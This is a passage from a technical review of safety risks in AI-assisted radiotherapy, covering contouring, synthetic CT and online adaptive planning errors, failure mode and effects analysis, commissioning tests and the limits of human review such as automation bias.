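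*Solution for the hot spots in adaptive radiotherapy planning for cervical cancer* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same problem in one woman in Qingdao. Her second session should have given 1.7 Gy to most of the target and 2.15 Gy to a lymph node, but the new plan reached 3.25 Gy at the target's upper edge. Doctors had already checked the contours. The team revised the goals and added a third beam arc, but the hot spots came back in the fourth and sixth sessions. Staff then moved her 1.5 cm, restarted the session and got a plan without hot spots. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that other factors may have contributed, but the Rochester cases make the edge of the field the most likely explanation.

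Anyone who looks at the dose distribution can see a hot spot of this size. In Qingdao the doctors rejected the second and fourth plans and treated with the original one. When a plan fits the wrong contour, the dose distribution has no such visible sign of the error.

### Synthetic CT

The dose calculation requires the density of each voxel, because dense tissue absorbs and scatters more of the beam. CT provides this in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1,000, water is 0 and bone ranges from about 100 to well over 1,000. MRI records a signal from hydrogen instead, and air and hard bone both look dark. A synthetic CT network, trained on pairs of MRI and CT scans from the same patients, estimates an HU value for every voxel of a new MRI. The planning software converts these values to densities and calculates the dose as if the image were a real CT.

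A rough calculation shows how a density error changes the dose. A typical treatment beam loses around 3.5% of its strength per centimetre of soft tissue. If the beam crosses a 2 cm gas pocket that the network has filled with tissue, the software underestimates the dose beyond the pocket by about 7%. The optimiser raises the beam's intensity to compensate, so the tissue there gets about 7% more from that beam than the plan shows. If nine other equal beams miss the pocket, the total dose there is only about 0.7% too high.

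Because of this averaging, X-ray treatment tolerates small errors in a synthetic CT, but a small dose error is also weaker evidence that the anatomy is correct. Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello (2025), in *Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography*, recalculated brain and pelvic plans as if the whole body were water, with no bones or air cavities. The mean target dose changed by less than 3% in the pelvis and 4% in the brain. A synthetic CT could therefore contain badly wrong anatomy and still stay within the 2% that many groups accept.

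Gaban, Pisaturo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic CT imaging for pelvic and abdominal MR‐only radiotherapy*, tested a commercial pelvic network and a prototype abdominal network, both from the Finnish company MVision, on 31 patients at a Swiss hospital. They calculated the dose from each patient's plan on the synthetic CT, on a real CT that software had warped to match the MRI, and on the simplified density map the hospital normally uses. The average dose difference between the synthetic CT and the warped CT was 0.16%, and between the synthetic CT and the density map it was 0.31%.

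Their abstract adds that doses agreed within 2% in "98.8% of pelvic cases and 93.3% of abdominal cases". These are percentages of individual dose figures, of which each patient has many. Counted by patient, the results look weaker:

| | Pelvis | Abdomen |
|---|---|---|
| Dose figures within 2% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Patients with every figure within 2% | 17 of 20 | 9 of 15 |
| Range of differences in target dose | −1.5% to +2.0% | −2.1% to +6.0% |

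(The paper lists 16 pelvic patients in its methods and 20 in its results, perhaps because some had more than one MRI.)

All the abdominal differences above 3% came from two patients with liver tumours close to the lung, where breathing blurs the MRI. In another patient, the model produced no image. Gaban and colleagues linked this to distortion at the edges of the MRI but could not establish the cause. A missing image is probably the least dangerous failure, since nobody can plan on it. The abdominal model also underestimated the density of bone, especially the ribs. The hospital does not use the model for bone targets, mainly because it tends to show bones as smaller than they are, which could leave part of the target with too little dose. The hospital also excludes patients with air very close to the target.

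Bone and air caused the most trouble in brain scans too. Lee, Ayan and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy*, found errors where bone, air and soft tissue meet in 16 of 25 synthetic CTs (64%). In one, the software filled air cavities near the sinuses with bone, and the target coverage was lower than on the real CT. In another patient, a badly placed receiver coil weakened the MRI signal at the back of the head. The MRI still looked acceptable to the staff, but the synthetic CT showed parts of the skin and skull as air. Lee and colleagues used an older method that relies on an atlas of normal anatomy, so the 64% rate should not be applied to current neural networks. They also give no figures for the dose errors.

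Surgery and implants can leave a patient with anatomy that a model cannot represent. Five patients in Lee's group had had surgery, and two of them had metal mesh in the skull. The software labelled the mesh as bone and the real bone beside it as air. The software Nella and colleagues use draws a closed skull for patients whose skull is open after an operation. This error is harder to spot than a hole in the wrong place because the image looks normal. The hospital excludes these patients from the start. Even with the hospital's exclusions, the dose for one brain patient with a target in the sinuses deviated by between 3% and 4% from the dose on the real CT.

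Zala, Lapaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Widening MR-only radiotherapy to patients with hip implants*, tried to fix the problem by adding patients with implants to the training data. A model trained only on patients without implants put air inside the body of a man with two artificial hips. This was a test on a single patient, but the result fits the other evidence. Models trained on 16 patients with implants placed the metal far better, and in four of the five rounds of testing no dose figure was off by more than 2%. Every larger error came from two patients with big pockets of rectal gas, which none of the training patients had.

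A synthetic CT can also come from the treatment machine's daily scan, without any MRI. Before a recent upgrade to its scanner, Ethos stretched the planning CT to match the day's anatomy and calculated the dose on the result. Zheng and colleagues found that this method handled air poorly, though in an earlier study they found the effect on dose negligible in most cases. Users of older systems cannot inspect the stretching, so an error in it can enter the plan unnoticed. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*, a review, reports that several institutions routinely use both kinds of synthetic CT in the clinic.

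### Online adaptation

Online adaptation combines these steps while the patient lies on the couch. The software uses the day's scan, the original contours and the planning goals to redraw the contours, assign densities and optimise a new plan. On Ethos, the doctor then chooses between the new plan and the original one recalculated on the day's anatomy.

*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven published risk analyses. In most of them, a hospital team listed what might go wrong and scored each item for how often it might happen and how much harm it could do. The review collects 300 failure modes and classes 49.6% of them as high risk. It lists 144 under human and process errors, 124 under contouring, 35 under data quality and 15 under changes in the patient's anatomy, with some counted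 under more than one heading.

Most of the high scores belong to the session itself, particularly imaging, recontouring and replanning. But among the high-risk examples that Balaji and colleagues print, the highest combined score is 4 out of 5 for frequency and 5 out of 5 for severity, and the three failures with that score all involve preparation or communication:

- a wrong dose normalisation in the original plan, for instance when the total dose and the number of fractions do not match
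- wrong dose limits because someone chose the wrong template
- a poor handover, so that the person adapting the plan does not know the details of the case

An error in the original plan or template can recur at every session.

These scores are opinions about risk, and the teams disagree. *Safety in MR-enhanced daily adaptive SBRT Radiotherapy* (Wilke, Christ and colleagues, 2025), one of the eleven analyses, lists 23 failure modes and rates six as medium risk and none as high. The Zurich team also scored how easily staff would detect each failure, and used its own cut-offs. Balaji and colleagues add that departments new to the technique tend to rate more failures as high risk than experienced ones do. The 49.6% is best read as a measure of where teams are worried, since it does not measure how often patients come to harm.

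The Rochester study counted actual failures. Staff could not complete the adaptation as planned in nine of about 1,000 sessions, which covered 50 patients. Rectal gas moved in four sessions, two patients could not hold their bladder, and the software crashed in two sessions because a contour extended outside the body. In the ninth, Ethos failed to register that it had finished the new plan, and staff treated the patient with the original plan after waiting about 20 minutes. These failures are disruptive, but staff know when they have happened.

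Other failures at Rochester were much harder to notice. Planners often define a helper structure by a rule, such as "bladder minus CTV", so that the software can rebuild it from each day's contours. If a planner edits the structure by hand, or builds it with a similar-looking button elsewhere on the screen, it looks correct in the original plan but does not update with the day's contours. The optimiser then works with an outdated shape or without the structure. Even the original plan, which staff keep as the fallback, can be misaligned. Ethos matches all the targets together, so large lymph node regions can pull the match away from the prostate bed.

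### Time pressure

Rochester's sessions took 20 to 40 minutes and Utrecht's averaged 24. During that time, the anatomy staff are working from gradually goes out of date. In one Utrecht patient's first session, the bladder grew beyond the top of the PTV before treatment finished. The team changed his instructions so he would start later sessions with an empty bladder.

Delay and haste therefore both carry a risk. A doctor who spends five more minutes on the contours may correct an error, but the organs have five more minutes to move. Balaji and colleagues include both kinds of failure: contours of critical organs that are wrong because staff hurried, and sessions that run long because a colleague is unavailable or inexperienced. The Zurich team compromises by editing contours only within 2 cm of the target. It accepts less accurate contours farther out because it assumes the dose there is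 too low to matter for organs such as the bowel.

Pressure also affects what people notice. Balaji and colleagues cite research in which planners working with the patient on the table became anchored to their first judgement or overlooked things in plain view. The Zurich analysis lists noise and crowding in the control room among the causes of lost attention. A proposed contour is especially easy to accept in these conditions, because accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes minutes that the patient may not have. At Rochester, accepting it also bypassed the consistency check, which Ethos ran only after someone had edited the contours.

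### One error from contour to delivered dose

The following example is illustrative. The numbers are chosen for simple arithmetic and do not come from a study.

A tool leaves out the lowest 6 mm of the prostate, which is two slices of the planning scan. If the prostate is an ellipsoid 45 mm long, the missing tip is about 5% of its volume and the Dice coefficient is about 0.975. The doctor accepts the contour and the planner adds a 5 mm margin, so the PTV ends 1 mm above the true lower edge of the prostate.

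The prescription is again 60 Gy in 20 fractions. The plan gives 2.85 Gy per fraction, or 95% of the prescribed dose, at the edge of the PTV, and the dose falls by 0.15 Gy for each millimetre beyond it. The table shows the dose at the true lower edge of the prostate.

| Situation | Dose per fraction | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct contour, prostate up to 5 mm low | At least 2.85 Gy | At least 57 Gy |
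| Short contour, prostate in its planned position | 2.70 Gy | 54 Gy |
| Short contour, prostate 4 mm low on 5 of the 20 days | 2.70 Gy, or 2.10 Gy on the low days | 51 Gy |
| Short contour every day in online adaptation, with a 3 mm margin | 2.40 Gy | 48 Gy |

While the prostate stays in place, the margin hides most of the contour error. On the low days, the error has already used up the margin needed to cover the prostate's movement. With the correct contour, the same 4 mm movement would not have changed coverage.

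The last row shows why contour errors matter more in online adaptation. Departments adapt partly to use smaller margins, and a smaller margin compensates for less contour error. Making this error on only one day would reduce the dose at the prostate's edge by about half a gray, but the tool repeats it every day, so the edge receives a lower dose than it would without adaptation.

As in the earlier example, the plan report and the physics checks would show nothing wrong. At Zurich, physicists and doctors discuss any plan whose PTV has changed in size by more than 20%, but this error is too small to trigger that check. The radiographers could see the error by comparing the contour with the lower end of the prostate on the daily scan, but that boundary is one of the harder ones to find on that kind of image.

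### Incidents, recalls and safety notices

Few public incident reports concern these tools. Balaji and colleagues searched two databases where departments share their mistakes, the international SAFRON and the American RO-ILS. They found no relevant reports on online adaptation in SAFRON and two in RO-ILS. Both described problems that the risk analyses already covered.

The public RO-ILS material adds little. The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) page *RO-ILS Education* lists 22 case studies, none with AI contouring or AI planning in its title. In the closest case, automatic image matching aligned a patient to the wrong vertebra. ASTRO's *RO-ILS Case Study 02* is titled "Adaptive Planning" but concerns repeat CT scans that staff review within about a day, not while the patient waits on the couch. Titles also don't always reveal the cause of an incident, so "Contour Delineation"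 may or may not involve software.

This lack of reports could mean that the tools are safe, or that nobody recognised or published the errors. Departments send RO-ILS far more reports than it releases, and its expert reviewers must sign a contract before they see any data. Someone also has to notice an error before reporting it. With the short prostate contour described above, the plan report would look normal and the patient would feel no different. If his cancer returned years later, few people would think to check two slices of an old scan. A team at Rochester found more than a dozen kinds of failure when it reviewed its own sessions every week, so a department that has reported none may not have looked.

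Recalls and safety notices are a separate source of evidence about failures, because manufacturers and regulators can issue them before anyone is hurt. Neither the review by Balaji and colleagues nor the Rochester study counts them, so this evidence does not show how many notices regulators published for AI contouring, planning or adaptive products between 2024 and 2026. A department that owns such a product can search its regulator's database by product name and software version. An empty result would mean only that nobody had published a notice there for that version.

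## Finding failure modes before use and explaining them to clinicians

Hospitals have published few reports of incidents involving these tools, so a department has to find most failure modes itself, preferably before using the tools on patients. The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which radiotherapy adopted from the military and manufacturing. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2016) published a version for radiotherapy in *The report of Task Group 100*. Older guidelines focused on whether equipment performed within its tolerances. The task group argued that many errors come from the workflow, even when the equipment and software work as designed.

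### Scoring a failure mode

A team drawn from all the professions involved maps the process step by step. For each step, the team lists what could go wrong, why it might happen and what it would do to the patient. It then gives every failure mode three scores from 1 to 10:

- Severity (S) is the harm to the patient if nobody catches the failure.
- Occurrence (O) is how often the failure happens.
- Detectability (D) is how likely the failure is to reach the patient unnoticed. The name is misleading, because a high score means that the failure is hard to detect.

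The team multiplies the scores to get the risk priority number, S × O × D, which runs from 1 to 1,000. Vandewinckele, Benazzouz and colleagues (2024), in *Pro-active risk analysis of an in-house developed deep learning based autoplanning tool*, give the scale that their hospital in Leuven uses:

| Score | Severity | Occurrence | Share of failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No effect | 0.01% | 0.01% |
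| 2 | Inconvenience | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 3 | Inconvenience | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 4 | Minor dose error | 0.1% | 1% |
| 5 | Limited toxicity or tumour underdose | 0.2% | 2% |
| 6 | Limited toxicity or tumour underdose | 0.5% | 5% |
| 7 | Serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 1% | 10% |
| 8 | Serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 2% | 20% |
| 9 | Very serious toxicity or tumour underdose | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | Catastrophic | 100% | 100% |

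In *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment*, Kisling, Johnson and colleagues (2019) analysed how the Radiation Planning Assistant, an automatic planning system their group in Houston had built, could fail when used for cervical cancer. The software finds the isocentre, the point where the beams cross, from three markers on the patient's skin. If the scan shows other markers or wires, the software may pick the wrong ones and aim the whole plan at the wrong place. The team scored this failure at O = 7, S = 9 and D = 8, giving a product of 504, the highest in the analysis.

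The safeguard has two checks. A separate algorithm looks for three bright objects that form a triangle, and the system flags the plan for a person to review if the two methods disagree. The plan document also prompts staff to check the isocentre by hand. With these checks, the team lowered D from 8 to 5, and the product fell to 7 × 9 × 5 = 315. O and S stayed the same because the checks don't prevent the mistake or make it less harmful once it reaches the patient.

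The product understates how much a check like this should help. On the Leuven scale, the software would pick the wrong markers in about 100 of 10,000 patients. Staff would miss 20 of those errors at D = 8 but only 2 at D = 5. The number of patients harmed falls by 90%, but the product falls by only 38%, because the scores are roughly logarithmic and each extra point means at least twice as many failures. The product is therefore useful for ranking failure modes but is a poor measure of how much harm to expect.

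Some failures scored the same with or without the extra checks. One was a physician approving a plan without reviewing it thoroughly (3 × 10 × 10 = 300), since no later step would reveal the omission. Another was a prescription that someone forgot to change from the default (4 × 9 × 7 = 252). The software cannot detect that the physician wanted a different dose, and the default looks normal to everyone who sees it afterwards.

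### What automation adds and removes

The Houston group later analysed a version of the same system that also draws contours. In *Curbing the Errors From Automated Tools Based On An FMEA*, Nealon, Balter and colleagues (2021) identified 290 failure modes over twenty 90-minute meetings. Of these, 126 do not occur in manual work. Automation bias, operator errors and software errors caused the ten highest-scoring failures.

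The team had decided to act on any failure mode with a product above 125, and 21 met that criterion. They removed unnecessary entry fields from the software and changed the training to stress review of the output. When they scored the list again, the highest product had fallen from 486 to 288 and the mean from 56.3 to 33.7. The team was scoring its own improvements, so the lower scores are weak evidence that errors became rarer.

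Automation also removes some old failure modes, which should be weighed against the 126 new ones. Cavus, Bulens and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of a fully automatic workflow for auto-segmentation in radiotherapy*, automated the transfer of scans and contours between the scanner, the hospital database and three commercial contouring products. The manual process took 30 to 45 mouse clicks and had 11 failure modes. Automation eliminated the clicks and eight of the failure modes, including the two with the highest products: choosing the wrong CT scan (315) and choosing the wrong set of contours (280).

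One of the remaining failures became worse. If a radiographer picks the wrong scan protocol, the new system reads the protocol's label and runs the contouring model for the wrong part of the body. The severity rose from 4 to 7, but the product rose only from 8 to 14 because the team considered the mistake rare and easy to spot. A department that looked only at products above 125 would never discuss it. Comparing the scan with a whole-body CT, as Kisling and colleagues' system does, would help because it confirms which region the scan shows without relying on the label alone.

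Cavus and colleagues analysed only the transfer of data and left failures of the contouring models for later work. Their claim that automation is safer therefore applies only to the manual transfer steps it replaced.

### Eight centres and a hypothetical workflow

In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero and colleagues (2025) asked eight European centres to score a workflow that did not yet exist. After the CT scan, software would do everything up to a final review by an oncologist and a physicist. The design deliberately omitted automatic checks. Each centre assembled a team of at least one oncologist, one radiographer and two physicists.

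Some teams score more harshly than others, so De Kerf and colleagues divided each score by that centre's highest score on the same scale. If a centre's highest scores were O = 8, S = 10 and D = 9, a failure mode with O = 4, S = 9 and D = 9 would have a normalised risk of 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.45. For each step of the workflow, they averaged the normalised risks of the worst failure mode from each of the eight centres.

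| Step | Mean of the centres' highest risks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Auto-contouring | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Automatic planning | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Planning scan | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Assigning the patient to the workflow | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Controlling software | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These figures are not probabilities, so 0.46 does not mean that review fails 46% of the time. They also do not measure absolute risk, because the normalisation removes it. The gap between review and contouring is far smaller than the variation between centres, so the two are effectively tied.

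Review would probably score high in any workflow designed like this one, because when the final review is the only check, every error the reviewers miss reaches the patient. Still, the teams' comments explain why they doubted reviewers would succeed. Large errors are easy to see and tiny ones do little harm, so the review has to catch those in between, which may look plausible to someone who did not draw the contours. The cause the teams rated riskiest was AI models that work poorly on patients unlike those in the training data.

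We can be less confident in the 0.07 for the controlling software because it reflects an expectation that technical faults would be rare in a system nobody had used. De Kerf and colleagues warn that a hard-to-detect software error could affect many patients.

### One hospital's safeguards

The Leuven analysis is smaller but more concrete, because it concerns a tool the hospital had already built. The tool helps plan radiotherapy after breast-conserving surgery on the right side. It predicts the shape and intensity of the beam at each position of the treatment machine, and an optimiser then refines the plan. A team of eleven listed 39 failure modes and rated 33 of them acceptable, five tolerable and one not acceptable. The table shows the main failure modes that needed a safeguard, with products calculated from the team's scores.

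| Failure mode | Safeguard | S × O × D before | S × O × D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosimetrist leaves an optimiser setting unchanged | Pop-up reminder | 4 × 8.33 × 9 = 300 | 4 × 3.79 × 9 = 136 |
| Patient is unlike the training data and the prediction is poor | Report comparing the patient with the training data | 4 × 7 × 8.17 = 229 | 4 × 7 × 3.51 = 98 |
| Software attaches the result to the wrong patient | Time stamps | 7 × 1 × 8.17 = 57 | 7 × 1 × 4.51 = 32 |
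| Dosimetrist enters the wrong prescription | Script fills it in | 8 × 2 × 2 = 32 | 8 × 1 × 2 = 16 |

After these changes, two failure modes, the wrong patient and the wrong prescription, remained tolerable and the rest were acceptable. These two have the lowest products in the table, but Leuven uses a risk matrix that accounts for severity separately, so a potentially disastrous failure cannot become acceptable just because it is rare.

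The hospital expected to use the tool on only about 30 patients a year. The team took this into account when scoring, since staff are more likely to forget a setting in software they open only every two weeks. A department can easily overlook this risk when it introduces a tool for an uncommon treatment.

The lower scores are predictions, because the team had not fully implemented the safeguards. They also appear to depend heavily on an assumption that staff will ignore the pop-up 3% of the time. Interpolated on the Leuven scale, an occurrence score of 8.33 corresponds to 3% and a score of 3.79 to 0.09%, which is 3% of 3%. The paper gives the same 3% for the chance that a dosimetrist overlooks the report. A 3% rate seems optimistic for a message that appears with every plan. If staff ignored the pop-up 30% of the time, the product would be about 245 instead of 136.

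### How reliable the scores are

Kisling and colleagues call the method subjective by nature, and several comparisons support them. In an abstract for the European radiotherapy society's annual meeting (ESTRO, *Abstract Book PART I*, 2026), Lucas and colleagues compared two experienced centres in different countries. Each centre independently analysed its own auto-contouring software. One listed 11 risks and the other 18, but only five appeared on both lists. Together they found 24 different risks, and each missed at least a quarter of them. Differences in software and workflow may explain some of the mismatch.

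Even when people agree on a list of failure modes, they score them differently. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, asked nine physicists from different centres in Ontario to score 63 failure modes of a general radiotherapy workflow. After group discussion, the physicists still disagreed more about detectability than about severity or occurrence. This is a particular problem for AI tools, because the argument for most safeguards is that they lower the detectability score.

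Multiplying the scores can also give the same result to failures that differ in severity. In Ontario, a collision between parts of the treatment machine and the couch had a product of 72. Using the wrong version of a plan with a major change in dose had the same product, although the physicists scored its severity at 9. Rangel and colleagues prefer action priority, a method from the car industry. The team looks up the three scores in a table to get a high, medium or low priority. The table gives the most weight to severity and the least to detectability.

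Action priority selected seven of the 63 failure modes, all among the 30 that the traditional rules selected. A shorter list is easier to act on, but the study did not test whether it contains the failures that later harm patients. Neither method accounts for the number of patients a failure would affect. Rangel and colleagues suggest adding a fourth score for this, which would suit AI tools well because their systematic errors recur in every patient.

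The usual response to criticism that FMEA scores are subjective is to check them against real incidents. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, tried this in Erlangen. When staff reported an incident, the reporting system let them choose from 23 failure modes in an existing FMEA or enter a new problem. They submitted 304 reports in 15 months.

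The reports revealed failure modes that the experts had missed. The original analysis had foreseen only 17 of the 31 relevant near misses, and the team added 16 new failure modes. One was that an experimental AI model could contour harmless tissue, such as a bleed, as a metastasis. The new failure modes had about the same risk scores as the old ones, so the experts had not missed only trivial problems. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) had found that the failure modes missed at a British centre were less critical than those the experts had foreseen. Kornek and colleagues think the two studies may disagree because they sorted the reports differently.

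The reports were much less useful for correcting the scores. Only missing, mislabelled or wrong organ contours were reported often enough to change a score. Staff reported them 68 times, and the team raised their occurrence score from 3 to 4. Twelve of the original failure modes received no reports, which could mean that they are rare, that the safeguards work or that staff didn't report them when they happened, so the team never lowered a score. Two team members have a patent pending on parts of the software they tested.

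A department can therefore trust an FMEA's list of failure modes more than its risk scores. It makes sense to start from other centres' published lists, have several professions add to them, and keep adding failures from local incidents. Debating whether a failure mode scores 120 or 130 is less useful.

### Commissioning

The analysis identifies possible failures, and the department can test for them on scans during commissioning. Kisling and colleagues ran their software on about 500 old CT scans and used the results to score the failures that came from its algorithms. A failure that happened twice, for example, had a rate of 0.4% and scored 6 for occurrence. Most of the failures the team had imagined never appeared, which was reassuring, but 500 scans cannot rule out a failure that affects one patient in a thousand.

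The first test cases should be consecutive recent patients from the department, included regardless of image quality. Staff compare the tool's contours with those drawn by hand before the tool was introduced. They check overlap and dose, and look for differences that recur in the same place.

Small tests are weak evidence that a tool is safe. If the tool contours an organ correctly in all of 20 patients, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit, from 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). If 1.2% of contours fail badly, as in the Liverpool study, a test of 50 contours has only a 45% chance of including at least one failure. A 95% chance requires about 250 contours. These calculations treat the contours as independent, so they overstate how much a test can show when several contours come from the same patient.

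Testing a tool on deliberately chosen unusual patients reveals failures much faster. Tozuka and colleagues found a failure rate of 16% in atypical patients. At that rate, checking 18 contours gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A department can find such cases by searching its records for the implants, operations, contrast agents and scan positions that it meets in practice. It should report these results separately, because a selected set can show how the tool fails but not how often it will fail in the clinic.

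**Scans outside the intended use.** Staff should also test the tool on scans it was not meant to handle, such as a child's scan for an adult model or a pelvic scan labelled with a head protocol, to see whether it rejects the scan, gives a warning or returns neat contours. Rejection can protect patients. In Leuven, the planning tool stopped with an error when a required structure was missing, and the team counted the crash as a safeguard.

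Technical tests miss many important failures, including mistakes by users. Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* that commissioning guidelines have concentrated on errors in software, equipment and calculations and have often omitted risk assessment. Yet in one FMEA of automated tools, user mistakes were the most common errors. A department can test for these by giving staff realistic cases with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong prescription or an unsuitable patient, and watching what they do.

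These results apply only to one version of the tool with one set of settings. Vandewinckele and colleagues likewise consider their risk analysis valid only for their own hospital's set-up and useful to others as an illustration.

### Making failure modes clear to reviewers

By this point a department may have test results and a long spreadsheet of failure modes. An oncologist who has to approve a contour in the time between two clinics will read neither, so the department has to present the findings in a way that affects how the oncologist reviews a case. The table ranks the main ways to do this by the strength of the evidence that they change what people do.

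| Rank | Aid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Practice on faulty outputs, with feedback | Experiments outside medicine, with better decisions in some tasks |
| 2 | Galleries of real failures and short descriptions of weak points | Experiments outside medicine on descriptions, which only partly apply to galleries |
| 3 | Warnings and checks at the point of data entry | Expert scores before and after, in radiotherapy |
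| 4 | Statements of intended use | Mostly argument, but the other aids depend on them |
| 5 | Training-data sheets and model cards | Mostly argument |

Better studies might change this order. Warnings at data entry are the most directly linked to radiotherapy, but their benefit is an estimate by the people who designed them. Practice is supported by stronger experiments, although these used tasks much simpler than reviewing a contour.

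A statement of intended use lists the patients, scans and body regions the manufacturer designed the tool for. A training-data sheet describes the patients and scans used to train it. A model card combines this information with test results and known limitations in a short standard format. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed this format. These documents are most useful when a department is choosing a tool and planning how to test it. They are less useful during review, because the reviewer would have to remember the card and recognise that today's patient differs from the patients it describes.

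A warning is more useful to clinicians when it names something visible on the scan and an action to take, such as "If the stomach contains barium, check its contour on every slice." A warning such as "Performance may be reduced in patients with atypical anatomy" is true of every product and gives the reviewer nothing to do. Most manufacturers' documents cannot give specific instructions for a particular hospital's scans, so the department has to write them from its own commissioning results.

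The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including contouring and planning software. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, asks manufacturers to tell users in the labelling that a device contains AI, what inputs it needs, what data they used to develop and test it, how well it performed and what its known limitations are. It also includes an example model card. The FDA issued the draft for comment, not implementation, and even its final guidance is normally not legally binding. A hospital that wants to cite the text in a contract should first check the FDA's website for a final version. Europe has separate rules under its medical device law and the EU AI Act.

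**Warnings and checks at data entry.** Warnings are useful because they appear when the problem occurs. The report planned in Leuven would show where a patient falls relative to the range of the 101 training patients for the volume and average density of each organ and target, and for their distances from the isocentre in three directions. A dosimetrist who sees that a breast is larger than any in the training data has a specific reason to distrust the prediction.

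Ordinary patients will often fall outside the range on at least one value. A new patient drawn from the same population has a 2 in 102 chance of falling outside the range of 101 others on any one value. With seven organs and targets, the report would contain 35 such values. If they were independent, half of all ordinary patients would have at least one outside the range. Many of the values are related, so the real share would be lower, but staff could still get used to out-of-range values and stop paying attention to them.

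Removing the opportunity for error is usually better than warning about it. Vandewinckele and colleagues preferred a script that sets a value automatically, and used pop-ups only where the planning software did not allow a script. Users still have to enter some information themselves. In the system described in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, they enter the prescription and the targets. Kisling and colleagues' software asks staff whether the patient is suitable, including whether the patient has an artificial hip that could spoil the bone contours. A wrong answer was still among the ten highest risks, with a product of 180, after the extra checks.

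**Practice and examples.** People can learn where a model errs if the errors follow a recognisable pattern. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues asked online workers to decide whether to accept an AI system's advice about defective objects, then told them whether they had been right. The workers did better when the system's errors followed a simple rule and when it failed consistently under that rule. Clinicians should therefore find it easier to learn to spot a contour that always stops short at the same end of an organ than one that fails for a combination of reasons.

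Telling people about an AI system's weak points can also help. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave participants short descriptions of how an AI system performed on particular kinds of case. The tasks were spotting fake reviews and classifying satellite images and birds. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the system's failures and rely on it more where it was strong. A gallery of failed contours, each with its cause, would give reviewers similar information in pictures.

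Mozannar, Lee and colleagues went further in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), with a training session in which people practised on examples and received feedback. The training improved accuracy by about 5% when people looked for traffic lights in road images with an AI system's help, but was less effective for answering questions.

None of these tasks resembles reviewing a head and neck contour, and most of the participants were not specialists. Clinicians know the anatomy far better than those participants did, but they have fewer chances to learn from the tool's mistakes. At the Liverpool rate, a reviewer would see a gross failure about once in 80 contours, and nobody would tell them about the ones they missed. In a practice session, they could review ten failures in an hour, mixed with normal cases, and get the answers immediately. The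 most useful cases would be the errors that De Kerf and colleagues' centres worried about, which are large enough to change the dose but small enough to look plausible.

What staff learn about where a tool fails can go out of date when the manufacturer updates the software. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found that a more accurate version of a system can make its users perform worse if it makes new mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust it. A department that updates its contouring tool should rerun the difficult cases, replace the old examples in its gallery and tell reviewers where the new version fails.

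## How well human review catches the errors

Human review is the main protection against the failures described so far, and experiments suggest that it works unevenly. In one study, medical physicists found about two-thirds of the errors that researchers had planted in automatic plans. In another, physicists noticed most wrong prescriptions but could not reliably tell a wrong PTV margin from a correct one. Doctors who edited faulty target contours usually corrected only part of the fault.

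### Why reviewers miss errors

The Royal College of Radiologists points out that automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output against the evidence, tends to develop with use. Anchoring bias is the undue influence of the first answer a person sees. Suppose a tool places the lower edge of the prostate 6 mm too high. A doctor with automation bias notices prostate tissue below the contour but accepts the contour because she assumes the tool is right. A doctor with anchoring bias moves the edge down by only 2 mm because the existing line makes nearby positions look plausible. If she had drawn the prostate herself before seeing the tool's version, she might have put the edge in the right place.

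Reminding doctors to be critical may reduce automation bias. It probably helps less against anchoring, because a doctor can examine every slice carefully and still not know how far the AI's draft has shifted her judgement.

Automatic contours also give few visual hints of an error, because they usually have smooth edges and a sensible shape even when they are in the wrong place. In *A Preliminary Experience of Implementing Deep-Learning Based Auto-Segmentation*, oncologists compared automatic and manual head and neck contours without knowing which was which, and for most organs they usually had no preference.

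Rare errors are even harder to catch. At the Liverpool rate of 1.2%, a reviewer who approved every contour without looking would be right 98.8% of the time. Temple and Rowbottom argue that human inspectors always make some mistakes, and that someone who seldom sees a failure may well miss it. Familiarity can also make reviewers miss systematic errors. The Royal College of Radiologists uses the term "review fatigue" for when users get so used to a tool that they stop reporting an error as it slowly becomes more common.

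Sometimes nobody checks the automatic contours before a plan is approved. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes a hospital's first year with a commercial tool, when staff were sometimes unsure whether anyone had done this check. In one case, a lymph node target kept the tool's default name instead of the hospital's own, which included the dose level, and the nodes were planned to a lower dose.

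### Editing a faulty contour

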